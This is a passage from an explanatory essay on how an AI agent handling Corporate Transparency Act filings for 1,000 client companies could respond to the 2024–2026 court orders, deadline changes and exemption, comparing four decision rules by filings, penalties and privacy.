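The agent can then sort its clients again. The injunction covers all 1,000 companies, so the answer is the same for each. A firm with more varied clients would have more work. For example, a company formed on 20 September 2024 had 90 days to file, so its deadline fell on 19 December, while the injunction was in force. After the stay on 23 December, the agent would have had to check whether FinCEN's extension covered the company, because its deadline had already passed.

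The agent should record two dates for each deadline, one that applies under the current orders and one that would apply if those orders were reversed. On 26 December the companies have no deadline, but a higher court could restore the duty within days, as Dvoretzky and colleagues warned at the time. The agent should keep 13 January as a provisional date until FinCEN or a court replaces it.

The agent also needs a list of what it did while the stay was in force. It can correct an email that told owners they had to file, and it can delete copies of passports that it no longer needs. Any reports it submitted between 23 and 26 December will stay in FinCEN's database. The agent should tell the companies it filed for that their reports are still there, and it should not describe the reports as "cancelled" in its own files.

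The agent's message to the principal can be short, but it should cover what the court did, what the agent has stopped, which date to watch and what the principal has to decide. Here the agent might write that the companies no longer have to file, that it is holding their reports, and that they can still file voluntarily. The agent then saves timestamped copies of the Fifth Circuit's order and the docket page.

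When a duty comes back, as it did on 23 December, the agent instead has to check the deadline first, because holding the queue could make its clients late.

### The four rules with 1,000 companies

The same agent would have acted differently under each of the four rules of conduct. Assume that it has all 1,000 reports ready on 3 December and plans to submit them on 20 December, twelve days before the deadline. Whenever FinCEN sets a new deadline, the agent moves its planned submission to twelve days before that date.

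The forecast rule needs two versions because specialists disagreed about the Act. One agent expects the courts to uphold it, and the other expects them to strike it down. Under the pause-and-ask rule, suppose 100 companies answer in December that they would rather file now, while 900 choose to wait. When the duty returns in February, 850 of those 900 decide to wait for the Treasury's new rule. The other 50 never reply, so the agent files for them by default.

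The table shows how many companies have filed by the end of each day.

| Date | Duty for US companies | Current-order | Forecast: Act upheld | Forecast: Act struck down | Strictest-ruling | Pause-and-ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2024 | Lifted by the injunction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 23 December | Restored, due 13 January | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 26 December | Lifted again | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
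| 1 January 2025 | Still lifted on the original deadline | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 23 January | Still lifted, now only by *Smith* | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 18 February | Restored, due 21 March | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 21 March | Due, but the Treasury will not enforce it | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 150 |
| 26 March | Ended by the exemption | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 150 |

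The agent using the current-order rule avoided unnecessary filings in December only because it did not submit reports as soon as the duty returned. If it had, all 1,000 reports would have gone to FinCEN on 23 December, three days before the Fifth Circuit lifted the duty again. The timing of an agent's filings can therefore matter as much as the rule it follows.

The same agent filed all the reports on 9 March, twelve days before the deadline. The Treasury had already announced that it would not penalise US companies, but the reporting rule still applied and no nationwide order blocked it. The exemption took effect on 26 March, five days after the deadline, so waiting until the last day would not have helped.

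The agent that expected the courts to uphold the Act forecast the rulings well. The Supreme Court stayed the *Top Cop Shop* injunction, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the Act in December 2025. But that agent's clients filed 1,000 reports they could have avoided, because a new administration dropped the requirement for US companies. The agent that expected the Act to fall was wrong about both rulings, but it didn't disclose any client information.

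The agent using the strictest-ruling rule filed because no order prevented a company from reporting voluntarily. Following the strictest ruling on wages costs the employer money, but here it reduced the owners' privacy by putting their home addresses and identity documents into a government database when their companies did not have to report them.

Waiting carried a different risk, because the Act allows civil penalties of up to $500 a day, before adjustment for inflation, and up to two years in prison for a wilful failure to report. The companies that had not filed by 21 March were technically late for four days, from 22 to 25 March. At $500 a day, the maximum civil penalty for 1,000 companies would be $2 million.

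| Rule | Reports that proved unnecessary | Penalties risked | What the agent could still reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-order | 1,000 | None | Everything until 9 March, then nothing |
| Forecast: Act upheld | 1,000 | None | Nothing after 20 December |
| Forecast: Act struck down | None | Up to $2 million on paper | It could still file, but not erase days already late |
| Strictest-ruling | 1,000 | None | Nothing after 20 December |
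| Pause-and-ask | 150, of which 100 by choice | Up to $1.7 million on paper | It could still send or delete 850 reports |

The risk of these penalties was very small in March because the Treasury had publicly promised not to seek them, though a later administration could withdraw that promise. The agent should have told the 850 companies that the deadline still formally applied and suggested that they ask a lawyer before letting it pass. It should not have sent their owners' personal details to FinCEN against their instructions, or assured them that missing the deadline was lawful.

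### Preparing a report without submitting it

The agent could keep most of its options open by finishing each report but not filing it. It would collect and check the owners' details, fill in the form and obtain the company's approval. In December 2024, Holland & Knight similarly advised companies to be ready to file on time if a court lifted the injunction.

Suppose instead that the agent had stopped all work on 3 December and could prepare 100 reports a day. If FinCEN had not extended the deadline after the stay of 23 December, the agent would have finished 900 reports by 1 January, and 100 companies would have missed the deadline. If it had already prepared all the reports, it could have waited until the last few days and still submitted every one on time.

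Preparation also has drawbacks. The agent has to store images of identity documents, which could be stolen, and a finished report becomes inaccurate if an owner moves house. The agent can reduce the risk of theft by leaving the documents with the company until filing looks likely. It can catch outdated information by asking each company to confirm its details before submission.

Asking for instructions that cover more than one outcome also helps. In early December the agent could have asked each company whether to file immediately, file only when a deadline was three days away, or wait for a call from its lawyer. The answers would have covered the stay of 23 December, when many managers were on holiday. The Treasury's announcement in March was a new kind of event, so the agent would have had to ask again.

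### The dispute since the exemption

On 11 August 2026, FinCEN announced a final rule that makes the exemption for US companies permanent. The rule took effect three days later. FinCEN also plans to delete the information US persons have already reported, about 15 million reports in all. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN Ends Corporate Transparency Act Requirement For U.S. Persons*, the deletion will cover information received before 11 February 2027, and FinCEN does not plan to confirm the deletion to each person.

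The 1,000 companies that filed in December 2024 might therefore have their disclosures deleted after more than two years. The agent cannot make this happen, and opponents are trying to prevent it. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October, as the California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Sues Trump Administration for Rolling Back Financial Crime Enforcement* (2026). They argue that the deletion would break federal record-keeping rules, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. In November two local prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, filed their own lawsuit in Washington, D.C. They say the records would help them pursue money laundering and wage theft.

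On 30 November, 19 attorneys general sent the National Archives a letter opposing FinCEN's plan to destroy the records, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Destruction* (2026). The Archives is considering whether to allow it. An agent should tell clients that deletion is planned, but shouldn't say that their data has already been deleted.

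Calling the exemption "permanent" is also misleading. The final rule changed the regulations but left the Act in place, and the government has acknowledged in court that a future administration could rescind the exemption, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update*. The states want a judge to set aside both the interim and the final rule. If they win, US companies might have to report again, perhaps with little warning.

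On 5 October the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Act, including the appeal from the Eleventh Circuit's ruling, as Pinner (2026) reported in *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*. The refusal left the Act standing, but the exemption still applied, so an agent that resumed filing for US companies after seeing a headline about the Act surviving would have been mistaken. Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026) advises companies to keep watching. The agent's entry for a US company should therefore read "exempt since 26 March 2025", with the states' lawsuit listed as the next thing to check.

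### How much depended on FinCEN

FinCEN made this dispute easier to follow than many others. It published a notice after each major order, extended deadlines when a court restored the duty to report, and promised not to penalise companies that relied on the injunction. In January 2025, it also confirmed that companies could still report voluntarily (FinCEN, 2025), so an agent that filed early broke no rule.

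Another regulator might say nothing for weeks, or insist that a ruling protects only the company that won the case. The main orders against the ownership rule covered every company, but such broad injunctions are much less likely since *CASA*. If an injunction covered only members of the association that sued, an agent with 1,000 clients might have to find out which of them were members and file on time for the rest.

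The example also involves a single form that a company can send at any time, unlike wages or food aid. Even so, the outcome depended on the extension of 23 December. If there had been no extension and the stay had lasted, the agent that expected the courts to strike down the Act would have exposed its clients to penalties of up to $500,000 a day from 2 January.
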